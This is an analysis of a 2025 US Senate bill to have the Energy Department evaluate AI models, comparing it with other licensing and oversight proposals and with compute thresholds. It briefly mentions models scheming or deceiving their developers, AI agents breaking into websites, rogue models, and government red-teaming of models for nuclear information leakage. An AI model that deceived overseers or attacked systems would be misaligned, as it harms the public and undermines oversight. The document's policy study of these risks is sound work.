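The Department of Energy, where the bill would place AI testing, looks after the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and runs 17 national laboratories. Those laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, according to the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), an agreement with the Commerce Department about who would test AI models for what.

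Under that agreement, the Energy Department would lead classified and unclassified evaluations of models for nuclear and radiological threats. It would also evaluate models for chemical and biological threats before and after release. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations for a broader set of dangers, including cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control, and would negotiate with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. The agreement runs for five years and binds neither side. The U.S. Department of Energy's web page *AI* still describes the NNSA as the government's lead tester of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

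The best-documented example of this work is the NNSA's testing of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic had released the model in March 2024, so the testing was not a pre-release evaluation.

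After a year of such testing, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the right answers. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. In real use it wrongly flagged some conversations, such as discussions of news from the Middle East. The project shows that the department can work with a developer to measure and help reduce a narrow and highly classified danger, though Anthropic took part voluntarily and had every reason to help.

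In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a partnership to evaluate whether frontier models can assist with real biological tasks. The U.S. Department of Energy has also built a testbed called Mjölnir, which attacks AI models and measures how easily they leak information or give in to manipulation. The department designed it mainly for the cybersecurity of energy systems, but it allows direct comparisons between models, which is relevant to the standardized tests the bill calls for. Ten of the department's laboratories joined a federal taskforce on testing AI for national security. The department said the taskforce was chaired by the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI.

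The department is therefore strong in one part of the bill's agenda, the use of AI to make weapons. It has much less experience with scheming and loss of control, which the bill defines at greatest length and which the 2024 agreement left to Commerce. An Energy Secretary setting up the program in 90 days would probably have to borrow people and methods from CAISI.

### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters generally present it as a first step. In a memo given to Axios, the sponsors contrasted it with proposals for a "hands-off approach" (*Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" (FedScoop, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). Hawley described it as "pretty modest"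 (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published the most detailed case for the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the rule that developers must disclose nearly everything about an advanced system before release, and the inclusion of even nationalization among the options to be considered. Its main criticism was that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it. This is slightly too harsh, since the Secretary may request information from a developer at any stage. But the Secretary has to know what to request, and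 the bill does not require a company to announce that a new model exists. The author also wanted the permanent plan to cover developers in other countries.

Daniel Ho of Stanford, whom Biometric Update quoted on testing in general, has argued that checks before release are important but insufficient. He also wants developers to report problems that occur after release. The bill defines an adverse incident in a way that could support such reporting, but it uses the definition only to set out what testers should look for. If a developer's released model hacked a hospital, the bill would not require the developer to tell the department unless the Secretary requested that information.

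Critics object mainly to compulsion. Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical plant security, concedes that the bill would not let the department oversee developers as a regulator. But he argues that a duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, is "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would be certain to grow into an active one. He is surely right that the scheme is regulatory, since a company that faces a fine of a million dollars a day for withholding its training data is regulated in any ordinary sense.

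The second half is weaker. Coyle notes that nothing in the bill prohibits further regulation by the department, but a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and the absence of a prohibition doesn't grant it. The only rule the bill lets the Secretary propose is a new definition of an advanced system, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The program could still build political momentum for stronger rules. Its supporters hope it will, and the yearly plans are meant to encourage that.

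Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included an Energy Department evaluation program with the same name and 90-day deadline as the 2025 bill's in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, called the program an unfunded mandate that would duplicate CAISI, which already had relationships with frontier developers and the national laboratories. FAI argued that the government had settled on voluntary testing when it created CAISI and should not reopen the debate by making disclosure a condition of release.

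FAI's greatest concern was theft. Model weights can cost billions of dollars to develop and still fit on a thumb drive, and every additional copy gives spies another target. FAI counted 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached its Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

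This objection has more force than the complaint about compulsion, because the bill has no rules on how the department must store what it collects. Coyle makes the related point that the bill doesn't limit the department's freedom to share the material, on its own initiative or in response to a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing law would offer some protection, since that act exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization commit a crime. But neither rule would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the material. Congress could meet much of the objection by requiring the department to test models on the developer's premises or in a sealed facility, and to keep no copy afterward. The NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests that useful testing is possible without either side sharing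 its most sensitive material.

By the autumn of 2026 some supporters were pressing for two measures that the 2025 bill does not include. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and dozens of other signatories urged Congress to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI. They also wanted independent evaluation of models before internal use as well as before release.

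### The bill in Congress

Ted Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and decides whether it takes up the bill, and he favors removing obstacles to AI development. In the weeks around the bill's introduction, he was promoting his own plan to relieve AI companies of regulation and was still interested in a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the referral to his committee as the latest action.

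The sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026, after a summer in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. In their letter to congressional leaders, reported by Solender, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The letter seems to be the most recent public step toward passing the bill.

Political conditions were poor for the bill. President Trump had just dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus on what to do. Other senators had their own plans, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce a new AI safety bill within days. Hawley was also working on more than one approach. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for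 ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that at a hearing on September 30 he pitched forthcoming legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, and that his support for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party.

The bill would have to pass both chambers and get past the President within about a month to become law before it lapses in early January 2027.

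## How do the two proposals differ from each other and from other US bills?

The 2023 framework and the 2025 bill have the same two sponsors, but they differ on most of the points that affect timing.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An independent oversight body, which the text doesn't name or place in any department | The Department of Energy |
| What triggers it | Developing a sophisticated general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk situations | Developing a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations |
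| What is forbidden without compliance | Nothing explicitly; the heading implies that covered work needs a licence | Releasing an advanced model |
| Standard to be met | The company maintains four programs; no standard for the model | The company takes part in testing and supplies what the Secretary requests; no standard for the model |
| Power to refuse | Implied by the word "licensing", with no grounds given | None |
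| Time limit | None | None for the testing |
| Reach over internal use | Unclear, since "developing" could include it | No restriction, though the Secretary may request information about an unreleased model |
| Penalty | None for working without a licence | At least $1 million a day |
| Liability to victims | Private individuals could sue AI companies | No new right to sue |

The main change is that the 2023 framework would have based permission on a company's practices, while the 2025 act would require tests of the model itself and Congress could use the results to write a later law.

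The 2025 bill is stronger than the 2023 framework in one respect, because the Energy Department would probably learn more about a frontier model than the framework's oversight body would have. The framework provided for audits of companies, but it left testing to the developers and gave no official a right to demand model weights. The department would, however, have less power to act on what it learned.

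The bill also drops the framework's provision for private lawsuits. People harmed by a model would have to rely on existing law or on separate legislation, such as the liability bill Hawley was promoting in September 2026.

### The proposals in between

Three federal documents came between the two designs, and each kept a different part of the licensing idea.

President Joe Biden signed an AI executive order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the senators announced their framework. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their red teams had found. Companies did not need a licence, but the reporting duty applied earlier in a model's life than the 2025 bill's ban does, and they had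 to report planned runs without waiting for an official to ask. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty on his own because Congress had never written it into a statute.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King revived the idea of a licence in April 2024 with their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*, which was also a statement of principles and not a bill. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. A developer would only have to notify an oversight body before starting a large training run, but would need a licence before releasing the model. Like reading C of the 2023 framework, this would require approval of each model, in this case before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open publication, for example, while a developer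 could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. The tiers could have shortened delays by letting a developer serve some customers while it worked on the safeguards required for a wider release.

The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned these ideas into S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024 (the 2024 bill). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an under secretary. The review would have worked as follows:

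1. The developer tests its own model with an evaluation that the Office has designed.
2. It sends the Office the results and a written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The under secretary may then start a review, and has to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough about the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the under secretary may prohibit the release. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review.
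5. The developer can request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Either has to finish within 90 days.

The 2024 bill had the kind of standard that both Blumenthal–Hawley designs lack. The Office would estimate a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create one of these threats without a frontier model. The model would then be evaluated for outputs that raise the risk above that baseline, and reviewers would use a standard rubric to decide whether the safeguards were enough. Measuring the baseline would have been hard, but a developer would at least have known what it had to show about its model.

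It is also possible to put a number on the longest review. Suppose the under secretary prohibits a model, the developer fixes it in *m* days, and a second review clears it:

(90 + 5) + *m* + (90 + 5) = 190 + *m* days

That assumes the Office accepts the notice immediately. The first review period starts on acceptance, so slow paperwork could add to the total time. An appeal could also add to it.

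Under the 2024 bill, a developer that had tested its model and given notice could lawfully release it until an official prohibited release. The bill did not call this permission a licence, which would have made release unlawful until an official approved it. Nor did the bill explicitly forbid release during a review, so a company could have given notice and released its model the same day, although few companies would have wanted to start a review that way. The Secretary could have closed this gap using the bill's power to regulate timelines, for instance by requiring notice 95 days before release. Anyone who knowingly released a model after a prohibition would have faced up to ten years in prison.

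The bill also applied earlier in a model's development, but only to collect information and set standards, not to require permission for training. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report their locations. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, at which a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 11.6 days. Developers would have had to follow standards for red-teaming and for protecting model weights.

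The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended, two weeks after the senators introduced it. Some of its language reappears in the 2025 bill. The two definitions of "deploy" are identical except for the names of the developer and the model. Both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and both count a person who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. Both also set a fine of $1,000,000 a day, as a maximum in the 2024 bill and a minimum in the 2025 bill. Whoever drafted the 2025 bill almost certainly worked from the 2024 text, although neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had sponsored the 2024 bill.

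That makes the 2025 bill's omissions look deliberate. It has no rubric, no 90-day limit and no power to prohibit a release, and it needs no appeal process because there is no decision to appeal. It also lacks the $50 million that the 2024 bill authorized for the Office. But its tests have a wider purpose, with scheming and loss of control at the center. The 2024 bill barred the under secretary from requiring this evaluation to test for anything beyond the five listed kinds of risk, so the review would not have covered a model's tendency to deceive its developers.

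### Why the licence went

Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley appears to have explained publicly why they gave up the licence. The closest they come to a reason is the statement of purposes in the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, under which "regulatory decisions" should rest on "empirical testing". That is an argument for testing before regulating, and so for postponing the licence. MIRI, the closest outside observer, read the bill the same way, describing it as creating "understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow". It also valued the precedent of imposing even small costs on AI development when necessary.

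The rest is inference, but the political climate likely influenced the shift from licensing to testing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models when governments were arranging the first AI safety summit. By the time CSIS wrote its analysis, the federal government was worried about overregulation and was opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS was describing the general mood, not this bill. Still, a Republican senator in 2025 would have found it easier to sponsor a temporary testing program than a licensing agency, and Hawley has since stressed how modest the bill is.

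If that was the calculation, it gained the sponsors little, since they were still asking for a vote a year later. The state of the science may explain the change better, because the bill addresses a warning from witnesses in 2023 that a licence needs reliable tests. The two explanations are compatible, but the bill's text supports the second more.

### The federal bills of late 2026

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates another political shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before that, he writes, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had dealt with the subject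 mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a long discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but still a net loss as written because of its effect on state law.

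Seven weeks later, on July 23, the two representatives and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set out to provide federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Its method was to regulate the company's practices. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a large developer would have to:

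- write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, the security of its weights, its response to incidents, and its decisions about release and internal use;
- pass an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version of the report;
- register with an under secretary of commerce, who would keep a public list.

This is close to what the 2023 framework asked of developers, but adds details the framework left out. The bill also uses licensing, but for independent verification organizations rather than developers. These are private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had opposed an Energy Department testing program, liked this design because it avoids writing technical standards into law and draws on industry specialists. Commerce would set the criteria for licensing verifiers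 and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Developers might look for the most lenient verifier, so the strictness of those criteria would matter a good deal. An annual audit of a company doesn't have to delay any particular model, since a developer with an approved framework could release three models between two audits.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version is the least prescriptive of the three main proposals under consideration in December and sets no binding federal safety standards, but gives the government power to block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

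In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading negotiations on another AI bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Courts could review a decision to block. A duty of care normally makes a company legally at fault if it fails to take reasonable precautions, so it partly overlaps with the 2023 framework's liability section.

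Cruz chairs the committee where the 2025 bill has been waiting. That bill is weaker and includes no power to stop releases, yet he was negotiating over such a power while it waited. The most likely explanation is that the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which Cruz had long wanted to do, while the 2025 bill doesn't mention state law.

Two days after Stan's report, ARI and cosignatories including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By October 9 the bill appeared to be a long way from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing in the session after the November election. In the House, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, had backed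 a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, 2026, as part of a package on frontier AI (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime". Its approval requirement resembles the Trump administration's practice under an executive order of June 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organizations to do the examining. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard, and that making every company accept them would take legislation.

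Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill most similar to the 2023 framework's licensing proposal, but it explicitly requires approval of the model. The framework is ambiguous about whether the company or the model would be licensed, though its text best fits a licence for the company.

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

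CAISI could cap the growth of capabilities and also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No other federal bill described here goes that far. The framework's licence might have been used to slow development if Congress had written it to cover training, but the framework's text does not mention the pace of development.

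The draft's 18-month wait would not apply to emergency orders, which the Secretary could issue to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed. When the sponsors published their outline in November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described this power as a "targeted" authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger", alongside civil penalties for ordinary violations. The outline also promised due process for companies and federal minimum standards that states could add to. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, made the case more mildly than her colleagues, saying that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

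None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, and they expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027.

### Approval and the power to block

All three December proposals let the government stop a model, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act requires approval, so a model is held back if officials are overworked or undecided, whereas under a bare power to block it can be released unless they act. The 2024 bill mostly relied on a power to block. The SAFE AI Act draft combines that power with tests before release, so a shortage of government evaluators could leave models waiting even if the Secretary never blocked one.

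Whether officials must approve a model or can only block it affects the mistakes they make as well as how long developers wait. Requiring approval protects the public better when officials know little about a model, because they can refuse on the ground that they know too little. It also delays harmless models. A power to block burdens developers less, but it works only if officials can recognize a dangerous model in time, which requires early access and competent testers. The 2025 bill would give officials early access, and perhaps eventually competent testers, but not the power to block a model.

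By the end of 2026 Congress was considering several powers that the 2025 bill lacks. Under that bill, the Energy Department could not refuse a release, set binding standards, restrict internal use, order a company to withdraw a model already in use, or limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

Giving the 2025 bill a power to prohibit releases would take very little drafting. The bill shares its definition of release with the 2024 bill, so a committee could copy in the earlier bill's power to prohibit, with its 90-day limit and appeals, and change "Under Secretary" to "Secretary". The committee would also have to decide which of the 2025 bill's many adverse incidents justify a prohibition. The five risks listed in the 2024 bill are narrow enough to serve as a legal test, but harm to civil liberties or labor markets is too broad.

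The 2023 framework's licensing requirement implies a power to refuse a licence, but the framework doesn't define the grounds for refusal, the time limit for a decision, or the stage of development at which the requirement would apply. The 2026 bills fill these gaps in very different ways. A licence modelled on the MONITOR Act would have made developers wait for a decision on every new frontier model. If Congress had followed the FRONTIER Act instead, a company with an adequate safety framework could have kept releasing models without waiting for approval, unless the government found one dangerous enough to block.

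## Which AI models would each proposal have covered?

The 2023 framework gave GPT-4 as its only example of a general-purpose model that would need a licence. GPT-4 almost certainly falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the senators' 2025 bill, so that bill would not have covered it.

### How to count operations

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it does about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the model weights). In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about four more. So for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

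training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, according to AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs*:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations

The bill's threshold is more than 300 times higher. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters go into the formula.

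Developers often keep these figures secret, but outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. That share is typically 30 to 50 percent, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development.

GPT-4 is a case in point. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Assuming 95 days at 33 percent of top speed:

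25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI gives the same estimate, but this is weak confirmation because its figure also relies on secondhand reports about the hardware. Even at full theoretical speed for 100 days, those chips would have done only 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4 could have crossed the bill's threshold only if the leak badly understated the hardware or the training time.

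### GPT-4 as a yardstick

The framework doesn't specify how a model has to resemble GPT-4. If training compute is the measure, Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives an idea of how the two proposals' coverage would differ. It contained 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, 25 of them with numerical estimates. Of those 25, 16 matched or exceeded GPT-4's figure. They came from eight companies, including ByteDance and Zhipu in China and Mistral in France. Only two models exceeded 10^26 operations.

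If models are judged by ability, the framework would have covered far more of them, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes published estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At those rates, two and a half years after GPT-4's release, a developer could match it with between 3 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 operations. The lower figure is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The framework would not have prevented an oversight body from raising its standard for "sophisticated" in response.

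### Models above 10^26

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI's estimate (operations) | Above the bill's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Disputable |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably, but the estimate is speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

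Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the 2025 bill's training compute threshold. The bill has no exemption for models already on the market, so xAI would have had to comply to keep selling it.

Some of these figures are shaky, including the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would have performed between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations. The hardware evidence seems more reliable here, so the bill would probably have covered GPT-4.5.

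It is less certain that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model when the senators introduced the bill, would have been covered. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company was concentrating on post-training. The bill may therefore have missed GPT-5, even though it was aimed at the most advanced models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two models trained with more than 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast ranges for later years. Epoch AI published a projection a month later, counting a model and its post-trained versions as one.

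| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 3–11 | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 12–38 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 45–148 | |
| End of 2029 | | 235 |

The count for 2025 was probably in the lower half of Kumar and Manning's range. The table above includes three likely cases besides GPT-4.5. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were also notably larger than earlier models. That makes about six models, fewer than Epoch AI's median.

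Nobody seems to have published a count for the end of 2026, so "a few dozen" is a forecast. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year. One reason may be that the largest runs did stop growing for a while. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new run of 10^27 operations until 2027, because a run that size would tie up at least 200,000 chips that companies also needed for customers and experiments. Secrecy is another reason, since frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

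The Energy Department would be better placed than these outsiders because it could ask developers, who know their own figures. But the bill lets the Secretary request records only from developers of advanced systems, so a company that put its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, could argue that it didn't have to hand over the records that would show whether the model was covered.

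### What a system "was trained using"

The bill doesn't list which operations count toward the total that a system "was trained using".

Computing power used for reinforcement learning should count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. It is less clear whether the computation used to generate the attempts counts, since writing an answer during training is the same computation as writing one for a customer. But the Senate text defines computing power to include resources used to "deploy, and run" models, which favors counting it. Including reinforcement learning could decide borderline cases. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only during post-training.

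Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, could bring many more systems into the program than the forecasts suggest. On the natural reading of the bill, the computation used to train the original model counts toward the new version's total. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system is also a covered developer, and the bill doesn't define "substantially" or set a minimum amount of computation. A start-up that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapted it for legal work might have to join the program, and would face the same minimum fine as xAI if it didn't comply.

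Distillation means training one model (the student) on another's outputs. It is one way to make synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated. Someone could count the student's own training, add the computation that produced the data, or go further and add the teacher's whole training run. The last option would be unworkable, because text written by chatbots is all over the internet. The choice between the other two may matter less than it seems. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on those and nine trillion others:

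- writing the data: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23
- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24

The total is 2.2 × 10^24, about one forty-fifth of the threshold. The student could inherit much of the teacher's ability and still be exempt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the general point that distillation separates a model's capabilities from the size of the original training run.

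Efficient models can also stay below the threshold without being trained on another model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and its main training run covered about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. GLM-4-Plus had the highest numerical estimate of any Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, at 3.6 × 10^25. Chinese developers may have passed 10^26 since then, but in 2025 the bill would apparently have covered none of their models.

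Computation used for failed runs and small experiments probably doesn't count, since those don't produce the system in question. This excludes a good deal of computation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, once experiments are included.

### A fixed number over seven years

When the Biden administration set the threshold for its reporting duty at 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had reached it. The senators kept that threshold in 2025. If it stayed in force for the program's seven years, forecasts suggest that many more models would cross it. Epoch AI's median projection rises by 155 models between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, or about one every five days, which would soon create a backlog at a testing office with no budget of its own.

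At the same time, the threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Even at the slowest published rate of improvement, 1.8 times a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 61-fold in seven years. An ability that took 10^26 operations to reach at the start would then take about 1.6 × 10^24.

Any new definition that the Energy Secretary proposed would need a joint resolution of Congress, which takes the same steps as a bill. The Senate text provides no faster procedure. Congress could change the number that way without a proposal from the Secretary, so the Secretary's power adds little beyond a formal way to request a change. Requiring Congress's approval does protect companies from an official who might otherwise extend the law to thousands of small models, which may be why the sponsors wrote it this way.

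The sponsors evidently expected the compute threshold to become outdated, since the Secretary's permanent plan has to allow for gains in efficiency. Kumar and Manning discuss thresholds that move with the largest training run to date. If the rule covered every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25, based on Grok 4. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models would exceed such a threshold in 2030. The Secretary may propose a new definition as well as a new number, so Congress might need to vote only once to adopt a moving threshold. That would keep the workload steady, but it wouldn't cover small, efficient models.

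### Is compute the right test?

According to the think tank Third Way, laws most often define frontier models by compute. The main reason is that a developer plans the size of a training run before it starts, so it can know early whether a rule will apply. Altman told the senators in 2023 that he would rather define frontier models by their abilities, but finding those out requires testing, and the bill needs a way to decide which models to test. The threshold also excludes universities and most small companies that build their own models, without a special exemption, because reaching it takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips.

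Compute is also a reasonable but far from perfect predictor of ability, at least among models built at about the same time. Grok 4 was the largest known training run, but Transformer reported that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The critics' best argument is that a model can make up for less training with more inference, the computation it does when someone uses it. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model they already have.

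*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better measure of ability. This is scientifically sensible but would be awkward to use in law, because customers choose much of the inference compute after release. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists other measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and numbers of users. Revenue and user numbers are also known only after release.

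Ansari concludes that thresholds help identify models that deserve attention but are not enough by themselves. That seems right, and it counts against the bill, which has no other way to bring a model into the program. If a distilled model turned out to be good at helping people attack power grids, the Secretary couldn't require its developer to take part.

Congress could lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That threshold would have covered at least 33 models in mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning expect it to cover between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Letting the Secretary add individual models on evidence of dangerous abilities would cover efficient models with a much smaller caseload, but it would give the Energy Department the kind of discretion it lacks under the joint-resolution rule.

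## Would either proposal have delayed training?

The 2025 bill would not have made anyone wait before training a model. The 2023 framework could have, but only if Congress had turned it into a law requiring permission to train. The framework's wording allows such a requirement but does not clearly call for one.

### The framework's licence and the start of a run

Under reading A (registration), a developer files its information and starts the training run without waiting for permission, even if the office that will receive the filing has not opened yet.

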